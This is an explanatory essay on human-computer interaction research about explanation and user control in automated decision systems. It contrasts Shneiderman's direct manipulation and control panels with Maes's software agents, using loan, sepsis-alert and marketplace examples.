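# Explanation and user control in automated decision systems: approaches from human-computer interaction

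## What an operator needs to see and to do

Human-computer interaction is the study of how people use computer systems and how to design the interfaces between them. Part of the field deals with automated decision systems, software that makes, recommends or carries out decisions that a person would otherwise make. These systems score loan applications, hold aircraft on course, rank posts in a social feed and, in the case of AI agents, complete whole tasks for a user. An operator is anyone who uses such a system, supervises it or can change it while it works, including pilots, caseworkers and people scrolling through a feed. Researchers often study how operators can understand what the system is doing and how they can change it.

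A loan officer at a bank that scores applications by software might see a mortgage application refused with a score of 598 and the reason "existing obligations too high". She thinks the customer is sound and knows that the customer paid off a car loan last month, so she wants to find out whether the software counted that loan. If it did, she wants to remove the loan and have the application scored again, or override the refusal by replacing the system's decision with her own. Finding out whether the loan was counted is a matter of understanding, while correcting the result is a matter of control, and a screen may support one without the other.

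### Two gulfs between person and machine

The psychologist Donald Norman (1986), in *Cognitive Engineering*, described both difficulties as gaps between a person and a machine. People hold goals in psychological terms, such as a fair decision for this customer, while the machine has only physical states, such as values in fields or a number on a screen. The gulf of execution is the difficulty of turning an intention into an action that the system accepts. The gulf of evaluation is the difficulty of telling from the display what the system did and whether it brought the goal closer.

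Norman divided the use of a system into seven stages, and the loan officer goes through all of them. She has a goal (a fair decision) and forms an intention (get the car loan out of the calculation). She then has to specify an action, and may get stuck because the form has one box for total monthly repayments and no list of separate debts. If she works out the new total, she executes the action by typing it in and resubmitting. She perceives the new display, which shows a score of 611 and another refusal. She then has to interpret whether the 13-point change came from the car loan or from a fresh credit report that the software fetched at the same moment. Finally, she evaluates the result against her goal and probably forms a new intention.

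Norman offered the stages as an approximation and did not think that people move through them strictly in order. Someone monitoring a process starts at the later stages, with a reading or an alarm, and has to diagnose it before forming any intention. Operators of automated decision systems are often in that position.

Norman's refrigerator shows how hard it is to use controls without understanding how they work. It had one dial for the freezer and one for the fresh food, but the two interacted. Norman suspected that the machine had a single cooling unit and a single thermostat, so that one dial set the thermostat while the other divided the cold air between the compartments. The instruction plate listed settings but didn't explain the mechanism. After each change, the temperature took 24 hours to settle, and by then Norman had forgotten what he had changed. He lacked a conceptual model, an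 understanding of how the refrigerator worked that would let him predict the effect of turning a dial.

An operator may also have to work out the answer herself from what a display shows. Hutchins, Hollan and Norman (1985), in *Direct Manipulation Interfaces*, give the example of a person who wants to control how fast water rises in a tank, but whose meter shows only the current level. She has to read the meter several times and subtract in her head. An indicator for the rate of change removes that step. Hutchins and colleagues add that practice can hide such faults. A loan officer with ten years' experience may find the screen perfectly clear because she has learned what every reason code means, but a new colleague will have to learn the codes too.

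Control narrows the gulf of execution, and explanation narrows the gulf of evaluation. An officer who has only an explanation learns that the car loan caused the refusal, but she cannot exclude it and can only tell the applicant the reason. If she has only an override button, she can reverse any refusal but has no basis for identifying the mistaken ones, so she will probably approve bad loans along with good ones. The two functions overlap somewhat. A list of the inputs behind a score also suggests which of them to change, and a control whose effect appears at once teaches its user something about the system, an idea central to direct manipulation.

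### Explaining a model and designing the screen

Norman's remedy was for designers to start from a clear model of the system and build every dial, message and manual page so that users could work out that model. This assumes that the designer has such a model, but nobody has one for a deep neural network. As Labarta, Hoang and colleagues (2026) point out in *X-SYS*, this is because the network's parts take shape through optimisation over data, across billions of parameters, and what they encode remains largely opaque. Research in explainable AI therefore tries to compute the explanations that designers cannot supply from their own knowledge.

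Explaining a model and designing the screen that presents the explanation are separate tasks. Labarta and colleagues trace the distinction to a programme of DARPA, the US defence research agency, which treated the explainable model and the explanation interface as complementary parts of one process. LIME, a widely used explanation method, calculates a weight for each input by fitting a simple model to the complex model's behaviour near a single case. For the loan officer, that might produce thirty numbers. The explanation interface determines what she can see and do with them: how many appear, whether they are shown as bars or as a sentence, whether she can click on "existing obligations" to find the debts behind it, and whether she can change a figure and watch the score move.

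Some interfaces present a single explanation. Others let users probe and compare, and a few are scrutable, meaning that users can both question the system and correct it. Replies must come within about a second to avoid breaking the user's train of thought, but the computation needed varies by orders of magnitude between explanation methods. If a customer appeals a refusal three months later, the bank will also need to know which version of the model produced it, and from what data. A mathematically sound method can fail its users on any of these points. When an experiment finds no benefit from explanations, the fault may therefore lie with the method or the interface, and researchers cannot tell which if they tested only one pairing of the two.

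### How much the system does

What an operator needs to see and do also depends on how much the system does for her. Norman warned that a powerful system can turn its user into a passive observer, while a weak one leaves her so much translating to do that she again feels out of control. The best-known attempt to define the range between these extremes is in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), which reviewed the remote control of undersea vehicles and set out ten levels of automation.

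| Level | What the computer does | What the operator keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | Every decision and action |
| 2 | Lists all the options | The choice among them |
| 3 | Cuts the list to a few | The choice among those few |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Freedom to take it or not |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion on approval | Approval |
| 6 | Carries it out after a delay | A veto, for a limited time |
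| 7 | Acts, then always reports | Knowledge after the event |
| 8 | Acts, and reports on request | The right to ask |
| 9 | Acts, and itself determines whether to report | Whatever it reports |
| 10 | Acts alone and ignores the operator | Nothing |

Through level 6, the operator's part in the decision shrinks step by step. At levels 7, 8 and 9 the computer has already acted, and the levels differ only in what the operator finds out. The scale therefore combines control and information in a single dimension. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, objects that this implies designers must give up human control to gain automation, a trade-off they need not accept. High automation can also make the operator's job an odd one. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described a growing class of jobs with "very high levels of responsibility and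 very little to do".

A single number also doesn't show which part of the work the software has taken over. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can then decide whether, and how far, to automate each stage.

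Hospital software that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, collects heart rate, temperature and laboratory results by itself and turns them into a risk score. Acquisition and analysis are therefore almost wholly automatic. When the score passes a threshold, the software sends the nurse a message recommending antibiotics, but she and the doctor make the choice, and only the staff can give the drug. The alert is only at level 4 on the ten-level scale because it makes one suggestion that people may ignore, but that rating doesn't show that the nurse had no part in the two stages that produced the suggestion. If a loose sensor has sent a false temperature, she can discover the error only by checking the patient or the raw readings, so a good alert would make those readings easy to reach.

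Now suppose the hospital lets the software order the antibiotics unless a doctor cancels within ten minutes. Acquisition and analysis stay at the same levels of automation, but the choice of action moves up to level 6. The doctor then needs a quick way to cancel and an explanation short enough to read before the time runs out.

### Following the system when it is right

For a nurse or loan officer with a good display and a working override, using them well is usually taken to mean appropriate reliance, which is following the system when it is right and departing from it when it is wrong. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, distinguish appropriate reliance from trust, which is an attitude. A person may distrust a system and have to use it anyway, or trust one mainly because it agrees with her. Appropriate reliance also differs from heavy reliance, because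 someone who accepts every recommendation from a highly accurate system will get good results without judging any of them.

Researchers commonly detect the difference by asking people for a decision, showing them the system's advice and then asking again. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) distinguishes four outcomes for cases in which either the person's first decision or the system's advice is right, but not both.

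| Who was right at first | The person keeps her decision | The person switches |
|---|---|---|
| The person | Correct self-reliance | Over-reliance |
| The system | Incorrect self-reliance (under-reliance) | Correct reliance on AI |

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, show why the sorting matters. They asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with help from an AI that combined an assessment of the photographs with an assessment of the specifications. Some participants saw only the combined advice, and others also saw the two assessments. The researchers chose the cars so that the advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the assessments agreed, so agreement gave no clue to whether the advice was right. Participants who could see that the assessments agreed still followed the advice more often, whether it was right or wrong. Seeing the assessments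 disagree did not change their decisions. Because the advice was usually right, following it more often tends to raise accuracy, so a study that measured only accuracy could have mistaken a more persuasive display for a more informative one.

The measure is harder to apply outside the laboratory. It needs a known right answer, and a bank never learns whether a customer it refused would have repaid. It also needs the user's opinion before they see the advice, but a loan officer sees the refusal as soon as she submits the form. Raees and Papangelis found 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance by what people did. Twenty used the two-step procedure and 20 tested novices, so they are an unreliable guide to how an experienced nurse behaves on a ward. Seven studies reported that their design changes improved appropriate reliance, five reported harm, and six found no explicit effect.

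### Four positions and where they part

Designers have taken four broad positions on how to meet the operator's two needs. Advocates of direct manipulation want people to act on visible objects themselves, in small reversible steps. Shneiderman argues in *Direct Manipulation for Comprehensible, Predictable and Controllable User Interfaces* that most users want the sense of accomplishment and responsibility this gives them. Advocates of delegation would hand the work to a software agent, a program that can act on a user's behalf without a command for each step. Under mixed initiative, either the person or the system may start a step, ask about it or take it over. A fourth group holds that a system should show the reasons for its decisions in a form users can correct, and that those corrections should change what the system does next.

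The disagreement comes down to four questions, all of them at least partly open to evidence:

1. Can a system do a great deal by itself while its operator keeps a great deal of control? Shneiderman thinks so, and the ten-level scale suggests otherwise.
2. Does seeing how a model works help people tell its good decisions from its bad ones? The case for correctable explanations leans on this, since a user who cannot judge a reason cannot usefully correct it.
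3. Does the power to adjust a decision make the decision better? The loan officer's override helps only if she uses it on the right files.
4. Can people supervise agents through long tasks? Someone who has delegated hours of work, or who is supposed to take over halfway, may have followed too little of it to step in well.

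## The case for direct manipulation

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, coined the term "direct manipulation" in 1982 for a style he had noticed in programs that people enjoyed using. Users felt they had mastered these programs, wanted to explore the advanced features, and liked showing the programs off to novices. Shneiderman thought an interface should be comprehensible, predictable and controllable, so that an operator can tell what the system has done, foresee what an action will do, and either get the result she intends or undo the action.

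In *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (1997), Ben Shneiderman and Pattie Maes debated whether people should control software directly or hand tasks to software agents, which Maes was building at the MIT Media Laboratory. Shneiderman called responsibility the central issue. He argued that people who feel in control of a program can answer for the decisions they make with it, whereas talk of intelligent, autonomous agents encourages them to blame the computer for failures that programmers or operators caused.

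Maes had suggested that autofocus cameras were a sort of agent, and Shneiderman took an example from his own, which Alan Wexelblat was using to photograph the debate. The camera focused on whatever lay in a narrow area at the centre of the frame. Wexelblat didn't know this and pointed it at the stage, so it focused on a poster in the background and almost all the photographs were unusable. Shneiderman took part of the blame for not explaining the camera, and thought that Wexelblat and perhaps the manufacturer deserved some too. A loan officer, her bank and the company that sold it the software could similarly share the blame for a wrongly refused mortgage.

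### Three principles

Shneiderman found that the successful programs shared three features. One is a continuous representation of the objects and actions of interest. Whatever the operator is working on stays in view, so she doesn't have to remember it or ask for it. LifeLines, a prototype for Maryland's Department of Juvenile Justice, drew a young person's whole case history as lines on a single screen. Clicking on a placement in a drug-abuse programme highlighted the offence behind it and the name of the person who had requested it. A note of suicide risk appeared on the overview, where a caseworker would see it without opening the right record first. Shneiderman acknowledged that this depends on fitting all the information onto one screen.

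Direct manipulation also lets users point, drag and press labelled buttons instead of typing commands in a complex syntax. They don't have to translate their intentions into the machine's language, which is much of the work in Norman's gulf of execution. Shneiderman also preferred using the hand to speaking because speaking a command takes up short-term and working memory needed for the problem, while hand-eye coordination can go on alongside problem solving. A loan officer can therefore drag a figure downwards while still thinking about the customer.

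The remaining principle is that operations should be rapid, incremental and reversible, with effects that appear at once. If an operator changes one thing and immediately sees one result, she can connect the two, which Norman could not do with a refrigerator that took 24 hours to settle. If she can undo a step, she risks little by trying it. This principle is the hardest to apply to automated decisions, because a nurse cannot take back a dose of antibiotics and a bank cannot easily take back a mortgage. For such decisions, the designer has to put the reversible steps before the decision, in some kind of preview.

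### FilmFinder

The standard demonstration of the three principles is FilmFinder, a program for choosing a film to watch, which Ahlberg and Shneiderman describe in *Visual Information Seeking*. It displays about 2,000 films as dots on a chart, with year on the horizontal axis, popularity on the vertical axis and genre shown by colour. The controls beside the chart are buttons for genres and age ratings, a slider with two handles for the shortest and longest acceptable running time, and further sliders for titles, actors and directors.

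Ahlberg and Shneiderman imagine a family using it on a Saturday night. They know only that they want something popular and recent, so they zoom in on that part of the chart and press the buttons for drama, mystery, comedy and action. They set the actor slider to Sean Connery, which leaves 25 films. They click *Murder on the Orient Express*, and a card with a picture and description reminds them that they have already seen it. The card also lists the cast. One parent wants Anthony Perkins and the other wants Ingrid Bergman, so they select both names on the card. The sliders move to match, and one film remains.

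The family never writes a query or gets an error message. Each control also narrows the others. If they set the director slider to Ingmar Bergman, the actor slider lists only people who appeared in his films. This prevents them from asking for a film that doesn't exist, such as one Francis Ford Coppola directed before 1935.

When a user moves a slider, the dots appear and disappear within about 100 milliseconds. Shneiderman (1994) reports in *Dynamic Queries for Visual Information Seeking* that delays of more than two or three tenths of a second are distracting. At the faster speed, users can sweep a slider back and forth and watch for patterns, and they don't need a button to run the search.

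A general-purpose version of the software showed how an overview can help people examine decisions, not just films. It plotted 4,700 young offenders by age and by the number of days before officials decided on a treatment plan. The rules allowed 25 days, and the chart showed more cases far beyond that limit than the department had expected. It also showed some odd lines that the researchers took for a bug. Clicking on the dots revealed that they represented young people from one county, all brought in on the same day on the same drugs charge. Shneiderman doubted that anyone could have programmed an agent in advance to look for such a pattern.

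Small experiments on this kind of interface gave good results. Shneiderman's laboratory built a similar program, HomeFinder, which showed 1,100 homes as points on a map of Washington, DC. Eighteen psychology students looked for homes with it, with a commercial program that accepted questions in ordinary English, and with a ten-page printed list. On the three most difficult tasks, they were significantly faster with HomeFinder's sliders than with either alternative. In another test, 18 chemistry students using a table of the elements were much faster with sliders than with fill-in forms.

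These students had clear criteria and databases with a handful of attributes. The question-answering program also dated from the early 1990s, so the sliders' better results are little evidence of how they would compare with a current language model. Shneiderman acknowledged that the method handled only fairly simple combinations of conditions and that blind users would find the controls and displays harder to use.

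### Control panels and the cost of surprises

Some designers prefer software that adjusts itself. Their programs keep a user model, a record of how a person behaves and what she seems to prefer, and change the interface to match. One proposal was to add advanced menu items once a user began choosing from the menus faster. Shneiderman objected that even occasional unexpected changes have side effects serious enough to discourage use. The user has to stop to see what has changed, and she may become anxious because she cannot predict the next change or undo the last one. Asking her permission first may also interrupt her work.

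Suppose a self-adjusting menu saves a loan officer one second on each of 95 uses out of 100, but on the other five she spends 20 seconds each hunting for an item that has moved. She saves 95 seconds and loses 100. She will probably also start checking the menu every time, since she can't tell in advance which uses will go wrong, and that reduces the time saved. If she could find the missing item in five seconds, the menu would save her 70 seconds overall. The strength of Shneiderman's objection therefore depends on how often surprises occur and how hard it is to recover from them.

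Shneiderman complained that advocates of user models had little empirical evidence that the models worked. His own evidence about surprises was not much stronger. He cited pilots who disengage the autopilot and owners of video recorders who didn't trust themselves to program a recording, but no experiment comparing adaptive interfaces with fixed ones.

His alternative was the control panel, where the user chooses the settings and they stay as she left them. A car's cruise control works this way. So did HyperCard, an Apple program for building stacks of linked cards, whose users began at the simplest of several levels and moved up when they chose to. Many were content to remain experts at level 1, whereas an adaptive program might have moved them up as soon as they got faster.

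Shneiderman doesn't object to automation itself. In the debate with Maes, he conceded "half a point" on adaptive software, saying that programs could adapt below the surface as long as users could still predict what happened above it. When someone saves a file, the computer uses a complicated method to place it on the disk, but she knows she will get the same file back. A car engine adjusts its fuel mixture, but the driver still only turns the key and presses the pedal.

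This concession fits automated decision systems poorly. The hidden machinery doesn't matter to the file's owner because she knows what the right result is and can check that she got it. A mortgage applicant can't make that check, because the machinery determines the result and she doesn't know what it should be. A bank could put a simple and steady form in front of a scoring model, and she still couldn't predict whether the model would approve her.

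Shneiderman (2026), in *Control panels to clarify user intent with Large Language Models*, makes the same argument about chatbots. The blank box where users type requests offers little guidance to those who haven't worked out what they want. He would keep the box and add a panel of choices for the goal, style, tone and format, on the principle that recognising an option is easier than recalling it. ChatGPT, for example, has 25 built-in styles that he says most users don't know about. Under his proposal, AI could still set the defaults and recommend options.

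He expects such panels to lead people to take on more ambitious tasks, but he presents his design without user tests. Chirag Shah, a researcher on information seeking who corresponded with him about the idea, suggested a competition to build a search interface that is useful and measurably better for learning than a blank prompt window. Such a competition would supply the missing evidence.

### A mortgage decision with sliders

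Most research on explaining automated decisions concerns retrospective explanations, which are given after a decision to show why the system reached it. In a typical example from Smashing Magazine's *Beyond The Black Box* (2025), a rejected loan applicant learns that she would have been approved with a credit score 50 points higher or a debt-to-income ratio 10% lower. On the podcast *Experiencing Data*, Shneiderman said he found the idea of retrospective explanations appealing but had seen few successes. It had taken him a long time to find even one good interface for them.

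Shneiderman (2021) would rather prevent the confusion that makes people ask for an explanation. In *Human-Centered AI*, he uses mortgage loans to contrast retrospective explanations with prospective interfaces, which let users see, before they commit, how different inputs would change the decision.

The difference is easiest to see with an invented rule. Suppose a bank approves any application that scores at least 10, and calculates the score like this:

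score = 2 × income (in tens of thousands of dollars) − 3 × loan (in hundreds of thousands of dollars)

A customer who earns $60,000 and asks for $100,000 scores 12 − 3 = 9, and the bank refuses her. In a retrospective explanation, the bank might tell her that the loan was too large for her income, or that it would have approved the loan if her income had been $65,000.

A prospective interface would give the applicant a running score and two sliders, one for the loan amount and one for her income, before she applied. As she lowered the loan from $100,000, the score would rise, and the result would change to approval at about $66,700. She could then reset the loan and try the income slider, or move both.

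| Income | Loan | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | $100,000 | 9 | Refused |
| $60,000 | $66,000 | 10.02 | Approved |
| $65,000 | $100,000 | 10 | Approved |
| $62,000 | $80,000 | 10 | Approved |
| $48,000 | $1,000 | 9.57 | Refused |

The sliders let her find the whole boundary between approval and refusal, whereas the explanation gave her only one point on it. Each extra $1,000 of income lets her borrow about $6,700 more. She might not have guessed that nobody earning less than $50,000 can get a loan of any size, which explains the last row of the table. Someone earning $48,000 would discover this by dragging the loan slider almost to zero and still seeing a refusal.

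Bank staff could use the same kind of screen. A slider that changed only the monthly repayments would have shown the loan officer how much of her customer's 13-point rise came from the paid-off car loan.

For more complicated decisions, Shneiderman recommends leading users through a series of steps that they can revisit and change, as online shops do at the checkout and TurboTax does with American tax returns. However, Dix, Turchi and Wilson (2025) argue in *Towards Explainable User Interfaces* that complex applications often confuse people even with the best design, so interfaces need explanations whether or not they contain any AI.

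### Limits of the sliders

A slider shows how the model responds to a number, not what would happen if the customer's circumstances changed. When she sets her income to $65,000, the screen shows "approved", but not how she could earn another $5,000 or whether she could keep up the repayments if she did. The slider also holds every other input fixed, whereas a real change in income may come with other changes. If the bank's model also counted years in the current job, a customer who changed employers for a higher salary would raise one input and lower another, and the bank might refuse her despite the slider's result.

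Sliders also don't show whether the rule is a good one. The customer can learn exactly where the boundary lies without knowing whether a fair bank would put it there. To judge that, someone would need to know how past borrowers on either side of the line had repaid. The sliders give the customer control only over her application, and a loan officer who thinks the rule is wrong still needs a way to override it or get it changed.

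The invented rule has two inputs, but a real model may have thousands. With ten positions on each slider, two sliders give 100 combinations and six give a million, far more than anyone could explore by hand. Some inputs, such as the pixels of a medical scan, mean nothing to a person one at a time. In 1994, Shneiderman listed how to choose a few sliders from a large set of attributes as an open research question. Maes objected in their debate that designers cannot keep adding sliders and buttons as computing grows more complex.

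*DimSteer* (2026) describes a writing tool that has a language model produce several responses to the same prompt, looks for the ways they vary, and offers the user a slider for each. Users don't have to think of a dimension first, as they do with Malleable Prompting, an earlier system that builds controls from preferences people have already put into words. Moving one of DimSteer's sliders changes the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to its output, but not the prompt.

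Sliders discovered inside a model suit writing because the user can read the new version and see whether she likes it. They might work less well for loans. A slider discovered inside a credit model could combine income, age and postcode into one dimension that no customer could act on and that a bank would struggle to use to justify a decision.

Even a slider with a clear meaning may stand for something that the person affected cannot change. A loan applicant cannot lower her age or undo a past bankruptcy, and a prisoner seeking parole cannot erase his earlier convictions. Other inputs, such as a credit score, only look adjustable. An applicant who needs 50 more points cannot set her score directly, because another company calculates it from years of her borrowing. A designer could lock such sliders so that users don't waste effort on them, but once most are locked, the prospective interface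 does little more than explain the decision before it is made. The interface may still be useful to an official who wants to see how heavily the model weighs a conviction from 20 years ago.

### A product adviser whose users wanted filters

People who delegate a search to a chatbot may still miss having controls. *Transparent by Design, Usable in Practice?* (Schott, Hienert and Kern, 2026) tested a chatbot that helps people choose a laptop. Users describe what they need, and the system translates their words into requirements such as price, screen size and storage. A separate program scores the laptops in a catalogue against those requirements, and the chatbot presents nine laptops. A button labelled "Why this ranking?" opens a chart of how well up to three laptops match the requirements, along with a table of the penalties the program gave each one.

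Schott and colleagues recruited seven people in the UK, aged 24 to 71, for individual sessions of about 40 minutes. The participants thought aloud as they worked through three tasks. They first searched for a laptop to meet their own needs. Next, they looked for a gaming laptop at about £600 and explored the explanation of its ranking. Last, they started with an £800 Lenovo for work, then had to switch to a fast HP under £600 with more storage. The researchers sorted the difficulties they observed into seven problems and rated each from 1 (minor) to 4 (critical).

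The explanation of the ranking was the most severe problem, rated 3. Four participants had trouble with it, although several liked the idea of having one. One of them found the penalties negative, and another asked "why is the price penalty given as 34%?" The explanation gave exact figures from inside the ranking program, but these did not make the program understandable.

Four participants also wanted more control or tailoring, which received a rating of 2. Only two of them wanted the kind of control Shneiderman recommends. One asked for a simple filter like Amazon's, and the other wanted to tell the system to sort by price, storage or memory. The other two wanted responses better suited to their request, such as a simpler explanation or a graphics rating for games. A better chatbot could provide these without sliders.

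Participants also liked having the work done for them. Six of the seven said they would use or try such an adviser, and four mentioned the time or effort it would save. Their wish for filters is therefore better evidence for adding controls to a chatbot than for replacing the chatbot with controls. Schott and colleagues recommend this combination, including sliders that update the results immediately, but they have not yet tested it. Their study had no comparison group and did not measure whether people chose suitable laptops, so it can't show that filters would have improved anyone's choice.

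One incident suggests how visible controls could help. The system inferred a storage requirement that a participant had never mentioned and ranked a laptop lower for failing to meet it. The participant learned of the requirement only from the penalties and found them confusing. A storage slider beside the results would have shown the requirement from the start, and the participant could have dragged it to zero.

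## The case for delegating to software agents

A storage slider helps someone who wants to choose a laptop herself. Pattie Maes was more interested in tasks that people would rather not do or would never get round to, and in her 1997 debate with Shneiderman she proposed handing these to software agents. She defined an agent by four properties. It is personalised, because it stores one user's habits, preferences and interests. It is proactive, so it can act or make suggestions without waiting for a command. It is long-lived and keeps running while the user does other things. It is also adaptive and follows the user's interests as they change. Maes compared it to a travel agent who uses what he knows about a client's preferences to buy her a ticket.

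Letizia, which Henry Lieberman built at the MIT Media Laboratory, fits this definition well. It collects keywords from the web pages a user visits. When the user opens a new page, it follows the links a few steps ahead and looks for pages that match those keywords. Letizia might tell someone who often reads about scuba diving that a link on the entertainment site she just opened leads to pages about diving in Florida. A bad suggestion wastes a few seconds of the user's time.

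Firefly, a commercial website that Maes helped to found, recommended music and films. *Kasbah* (Chavez, 1997), a thesis that Maes supervised, explains how it worked. Users rated albums or films from 1 to 7. The program looked for the people whose ratings were most similar to a user's and recommended whatever they had liked that the user hadn't rated. Some researchers refused to call Firefly an agent because they thought it was not autonomous or long-lived enough.

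### Why people would have to delegate

Maes based her argument on three changes in computing. First, the information people dealt with had become vast and unstable. In the 1970s, a computer typically had one user, and every file was where that user had put it. On the web, a page may move or vanish overnight, and Maes thought nobody could draw a useful picture of the whole web the way FilmFinder did for its collection of films. Second, computers were becoming a consumer product, and most new users had no training; many could not program a video recorder. Third, people were using computers for more and more tasks but had no more attention to give them. An overloaded professor hands work to students or an assistant, even work she could do well herself. Maes expected computer users to become similarly overloaded and saw "no other solution than to delegate".

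A search engine can handle a vast and changing web while acting only when the user types a query, so the web's size and changes don't by themselves call for agents. Untrained users need simpler software, but someone who can't set a video recorder may also struggle to notice that an agent has misinterpreted her request.

The shortage of attention is a stronger argument for agents, since even a perfect interface takes some of the user's time for every task. This matters most for tasks that are too small to be worth the time. Chavez suspected that people fill their attics with unwanted things because selling them takes so much effort. Without an agent, the owner would realistically leave these things in the attic, even with a good interface for selling them.

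### Selling a CD on Kasbah

Chavez built Kasbah, an online marketplace, for small sales of this kind. Maes's example was someone who wants to sell a CD of U2's *The Joshua Tree*. He fills in a form with an asking price of $12, a minimum of $9 and a deadline two months away, and picks one of three bargaining styles. His agent then finds other agents whose owners want the CD and offers it to them at $12. If none will pay that, it lowers the price until it makes a deal or the deadline passes.

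The bargaining style determines how the price falls:

price = asking price − (asking price − floor) × (days elapsed ÷ days allowed)^N

The exponent N is 1 for an "anxious" seller, 2 for a "cool-headed" one and 3 for a "greedy" one. Maes's seller wants his agent to be tough and hold out until close to the deadline, so he would choose the greedy style. Over 60 days, the three styles give these prices:

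| Day | Anxious | Cool-headed | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $12.00 | $12.00 | $12.00 |
| 30 | $10.50 | $11.25 | $11.63 |
| 45 | $9.75 | $10.31 | $10.73 |
| 54 | $9.30 | $9.57 | $9.81 |
| 60 | $9.00 | $9.00 | $9.00 |

If a buyer's agent has a standing offer of $10.50, an anxious selling agent accepts it on day 30 and a greedy one on day 48. In those 18 days a better offer may arrive, or the buyer may get the CD from someone else.

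The seller decides what to sell, sets the limits on price and time, and picks the style. He can change any of these while the agent is running, or delete it. He gives up the choice of whom to approach and when to make or accept an offer. The agent also can't act on anything the form leaves out, so it will never take $8 from a friend of his, even if the seller would.

How much control an agent's owner keeps depends partly on rules outside the software. In the music version of Kasbah, the agents told both owners when they had agreed on a deal, and either owner could refuse to complete it. This is close to level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where the computer needs approval to carry out its suggestion. In *A Real-Life Experiment in Creating an Agent Marketplace*, Chavez, Dreilinger and colleagues describe a trial in which the deals were binding. That rule put very similar agents at level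 7, where the operator learns of a decision after the computer has carried it out.

The trial took place at a Media Lab symposium in October 1996. Each of the 171 guests received three objects, such as a mug or a box of chocolates, and some play money. In six hours they created 625 agents, 510 of which made deals. The organisers added agents just before closing time to clear the leftover goods, so the figures probably overstate how active the market was.

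The guests monitored their agents closely. They made an average of 6.5 changes or deletions each, and some skipped talks to follow the trading. For most goods, "frugal" buying agents, which raise their offers slowest, were the most likely to make a deal. Chavez and colleagues suggest that this was because owners changed the prices by hand. The guests clearly had control, but the agents may not have saved them any attention.

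Chavez kept the pricing rule simple because he thought people would trust an agent only if they could predict what it would do. He had tried Kasbah on about ten students and a professor from his own research group. Many were disappointed that their agents were so simple, but most of them asked for more market information rather than cleverer bargaining. Kasbah's agents hardly fit Maes's definition of an agent. They run for weeks and take the initiative, but they learn nothing about their owners. They follow settings on a form, which is much like the control panels Shneiderman recommended.

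### The car mechanic

In the debate, Maes answered the objection that good visual displays make agents unnecessary. She said that even if her car had a perfect interface for fixing the engine, she would want someone else to fix it. The comparison works less well for films, because many people enjoy choosing one, although Maes thought that even then people sometimes want to be "couch-potatoes" and wait for a suggestion.

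She used the example of the mechanic again to answer the objection that agents take away control. She tells him what to repair and lets him decide how, and she doesn't mind losing control over the details as long as he does the job reasonably well and saves her time.

Maes also responded to the objection that agents make people dumb, raised by Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist known for his work on virtual reality. She granted that she would never learn about cars if she never fixed one. But she said that she wanted to learn about other things, and that her ignorance would do no harm as long as she could always call a mechanic.

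This does not fully answer the objection. Lanier, in *Agents of Alienation*, was less worried about lost skills than about the crude model of a person's interests that an agent relies on. He thought people unconsciously limit themselves to what fits the model, and so make the program look smarter than it is. A mechanic has no such effect on his customers, because he doesn't choose what they read. But Lanier's evidence was thin and came mainly from watching people adapt to Apple's Newton, an early pocket computer.

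Maes later helped to study what people lose by delegating mental work. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) had people write essays with a language model, a search engine or no tools. Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?* reports that the brains of those using ChatGPT were less engaged than those of people working unaided, and that other scientists warned against reading too much into a small experiment. One would also expect lower brain activity when people hand over part of a task, and it does not show that they know less afterwards.

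The comparison with a mechanic is weakest on accountability. If a mechanic botches the brakes, the customer can demand a repair or sue him, but nobody can sue a Kasbah agent. Rogers, in *AI Agents Are Here. How Much Should We Let Them Do?*, quotes a 1995 interview in which Maes predicted that people would ask who is responsible when an agent buys something its owner doesn't want. In the debate, she argued that owners should take responsibility for their agents, as for any other software running on their behalf. That would give owners a liability they don't have when a mechanic makes a mistake. Chavez wondered whether an owner could reject a deal because the agent hadn't worked as promised. He avoided the problem in the music version by telling users that they had no legal obligation to accept any deal.

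Checking the work is also harder. A driver can at least tell whether the car starts, but a seller who gets $10 for his CD can't tell whether another buyer would have paid $11.50. In Chavez's test with his research group, the agents accepted deals that met their price even when better ones were available. Some users noticed, but they were specialists watching a market of about 30 agents.

Later evidence suggests that people can easily miss a poor result. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees of the AI company let agents built on language models trade their belongings without asking them for approval. The researchers ran four parallel versions of the market and, in two of them, randomly gave some people a weaker model. On average, the stronger model sold the same item for $2.68 more and paid $2.45 less when buying. The median price was $12. Participants still rated the two models'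 deals as equally fair, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a 1-to-7 scale where 4 meant fair to both sides.

Anthropic's agents were also far less predictable than Kasbah's. A Kasbah seller could work out his agent's price for any day, whereas telling an Anthropic agent to bargain hard had no significant effect on prices. Still, 46% of the participants who answered said they would pay for such a service. Chavez and his colleagues had expected that people's need to understand their agents would limit how sophisticated the agents could become. The volunteers in Anthropic's study accepted sophisticated agents, but they were Anthropic employees, and the company gave each of them $100 to spend.

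Maes limited her claims to problems where mistakes do little harm. When an audience member asked about medical systems and cockpits, she said she had worked on problems of that kind, where an agent might suggest the wrong web page. She believed it would be very hard to make agents that always do the right thing. Her argument is therefore weak support for software that refuses mortgages or orders antibiotics by itself.

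### Where the debaters came together

In a written statement for one of the debates, Maes predicted that direct manipulation would "have to give way to some form of delegation" (Maes, Shneiderman and Miller, 1997, *Intelligent Software Agents vs. User-Controlled Direct Manipulation*). On stage she was more conciliatory, and called it a misconception that agents are an alternative to direct manipulation. An agent operates an application much as its user does and can't foresee everything the user will want, so the user still needs a good interface of their own and a way to bypass the agent. Maes presented two conditions for a successful design on a slide that Shneiderman said he might have written himself. Users must understand what the agent does and where its limits are, and they must be able to hand over tasks without ever feeling out of control.

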